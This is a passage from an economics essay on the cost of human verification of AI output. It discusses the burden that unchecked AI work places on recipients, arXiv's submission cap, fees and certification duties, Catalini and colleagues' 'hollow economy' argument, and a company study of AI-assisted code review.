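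To include fatigue in the calculation, a researcher could ask how much ordinary work people would do to avoid an hour of supervising AI, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much pay people would give up for a better explanation. If the answer were 12 minutes, six hours of supervising a week would be as burdensome as 72 minutes of ordinary work, which is more than half of the 2.2 hours that the average American user reports saving. If supervising is more pleasant than the work it replaces, this adjustment would increase the estimated benefit.

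### When the recipient does the checking

If a sender saves ten minutes by not checking their work, and twelve recipients each spend three minutes working out what is wrong with it, the recipients lose 36 minutes between them. Careful senders suffer as well, because recipients who can't tell whose work is sound start to check everybody's.

Survey respondents at JetBrains spent an average of about 53 minutes a week on material from colleagues that they suspected came from AI. Some of that material may have been good, so the time was not necessarily all lost. AI also takes up the time of people who don't use it. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots, mostly dealing with their students' use of them.

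Courts have the same problem. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, describes a recent case in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion containing invented citations. The opposing lawyers found them, and their client presumably paid for the time spent checking.

Scientists are now posting far more papers for each other to read. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in a month two years earlier. Its moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

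Reports of software flaws can be valuable and still overwhelm the people who receive them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The final share should be higher, because some of the reports were probably too recent to have been acted on. But users aren't protected until a maintainer has confirmed the flaw, written a fix and got them to install it, and AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than it has sped up these later steps.

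### Caps, fees and duties to check first

A cap on each sender is the easiest remedy to enforce, since the recipient only has to count. The total can still rise if more people submit. Submissions to arXiv rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026), though they might have risen faster without the cap. A cap also restricts a careful researcher with three good papers more than a careless one with two bad ones. It suits recipients who must reduce their load immediately and can't judge quality without much effort.

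A fee makes senders consider the recipient's time. Suppose it costs $25 to assess a submission, and acceptance is worth $500 to the sender. Someone whose work has a 2% chance of acceptance expects to gain $10, so a $25 fee deters them, while someone with a 50% chance will still submit. But $25 is a much greater burden for a student than for a company. A fee also makes no sense for flaw reports, where the sender is often doing the recipient a favour. A deposit that the recipient returns for any serious submission would avoid both problems, at least for people who can spare the money for a few weeks.

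Requiring senders to check their work first goes further, because it can prevent bad submissions instead of putting a price on them. Frey mentions a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research. Such a rule makes most sense when a document has many readers, since the sender checks once and usually knows the material best. But people can sign a certificate without checking. The rule has some force in court because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes and judges can punish mistakes, whereas a website that takes 40,000 papers a month has no opposing lawyers to look for them.

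Senders can instead supply evidence that takes little time to check. Someone reporting a software flaw could include a program that triggers it and a tested fix, and an author could place the source beside each claim. A recipient who spends two minutes running a test instead of two hours reproducing a flaw gets most of the benefit of a duty without having to trust anyone. Where no such evidence exists, a deposit and random audits are probably the best substitute, with a cap in place during the months it takes to set them up.

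### Will people's checking remain scarce?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect these problems to spread through the whole economy. In their model, more computing power and knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience and falls much more slowly. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Firms still deploy AI for work in this gap, which is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

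Their best argument for this requires only that a firm bear some, but not all, of the harm its mistakes cause. It holds even if AI is reliable and managers are sensible. Suppose a check finds 60% of errors and the firm bears a fifth of the harm, while customers and strangers bear the rest.

| Outputs with an error | Harm per error | Cost of a check | Value of a check to everyone | Value to the firm | Result |
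|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 | $50 | $120 | $24 | The firm skips a worthwhile check |
| 0.5% | $10,000 | $50 | $30 | $6 | The firm is right to skip it |
| 0.5% | $40,000 | $50 | $120 | $24 | The firm skips a worthwhile check |
| 2% | $10,000 | $10 | $120 | $24 | The firm checks |

This is the conflict between worker and employer in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, but here it is between a firm and everyone it affects. Each skipped check looks like a productivity gain at the time, and the harm comes later and elsewhere. Catalini and colleagues call the result a hollow economy, in which measured output grows quickly but useful output doesn't. In the first row, the firm would check if the law made it bear more than about 42% of the harm, which is why Catalini and colleagues want stricter liability.

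They add that the supply of capable checkers may shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing its simpler parts, which AI is taking over. Senior experts, meanwhile, are turning their knowledge into training data for their replacements. There is some evidence that junior jobs are being lost. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US jobs 19% below that of their peers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive it, at least up to the end of 2024. This weakens the link to AI, though perhaps only for the early chatbots.

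Opponents accept the arithmetic in the table but dispute where the economy is heading. As error rates fall, more work moves from the first row to the second, where nobody needs to check. Better tools move work to the last row, where checking takes so little effort that even a selfish firm does it. Lean already makes checking this easy for mathematical proofs, and automated tests do the same for parts of software. Human biology doesn't determine the resources needed to run a test. On this view, the present shortage will last only while firms still read AI output the way they used to read a colleague's work.

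Based on Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking figures, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol would let the same people cover about 3.3 times as many statements, because a much smaller share would need a person's judgment. The need for human attention fell if the volume of AI output grew by less than this factor between the two models, and rose despite the better model if it grew by more.

The economist Pascual Restrepo presents an extreme version of the opposing case in a model that Catalini and colleagues summarise. In it, AI eventually automates every task that growth depends on, and the economy grows with computing power whether or not people take part. Catalini and colleagues reply that he assumes away the problem of checking whether the machines did what people wanted. They also doubt that AI can do this checking, because a checker with the same training as the AI that did the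 work has the same blind spots. Still, their own model allows for tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect, faster training of experts with AI, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight fails. The dispute is therefore about which costs fall faster, a question that data can settle.

The most informative case so far is a software company that set out to double its output per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of the developers' activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. They also worked about one more day a month, but the extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

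| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Those who disagree with Catalini and colleagues can fairly say that this company tripled its total volume of changes, gave much of the checking to machines and suffered no visible harm. Catalini and colleagues could answer that they predict no visible harm in the early years, while hidden faults build up. The measures also miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues warn. In addition, people at the company still reviewed two-thirds of its changes, though half of all changes got only an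 approval without comment.

An audit could separate the two explanations. Every year, experts would examine a random sample of accepted work, with plenty of time and without knowing which reviewer had passed it. Catalini and colleagues would be wrong if the time people spent checking each piece of finished work kept falling over several generations of models, while the audits found no more serious errors than before. It would also count against them if AI reviewers reliably caught the errors that AI authors made, or if insurers covered unchecked AI work at low premiums and stayed profitable. And if people who learned their trade with AI found planted errors as often as their older colleagues do, there would be much less reason to worry about a shrinking supply of checkers.

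The opposing case would be hard to defend if the audits found more serious errors while reversals and complaints stayed flat. It would also be weaker if review kept taking a growing share of labour after firms had had years to reorganise. That share has risen so far in Chen and Stratton's data, but those firms had only recently adopted agents. The case could also fail if firms respond to every gain in reliability by giving the AI more important work, because the need for checking would then remain however good the models become. In the third row of the table, for example, errors are four times rarer than in the first row, but each does four times as much damage because the work is more important.
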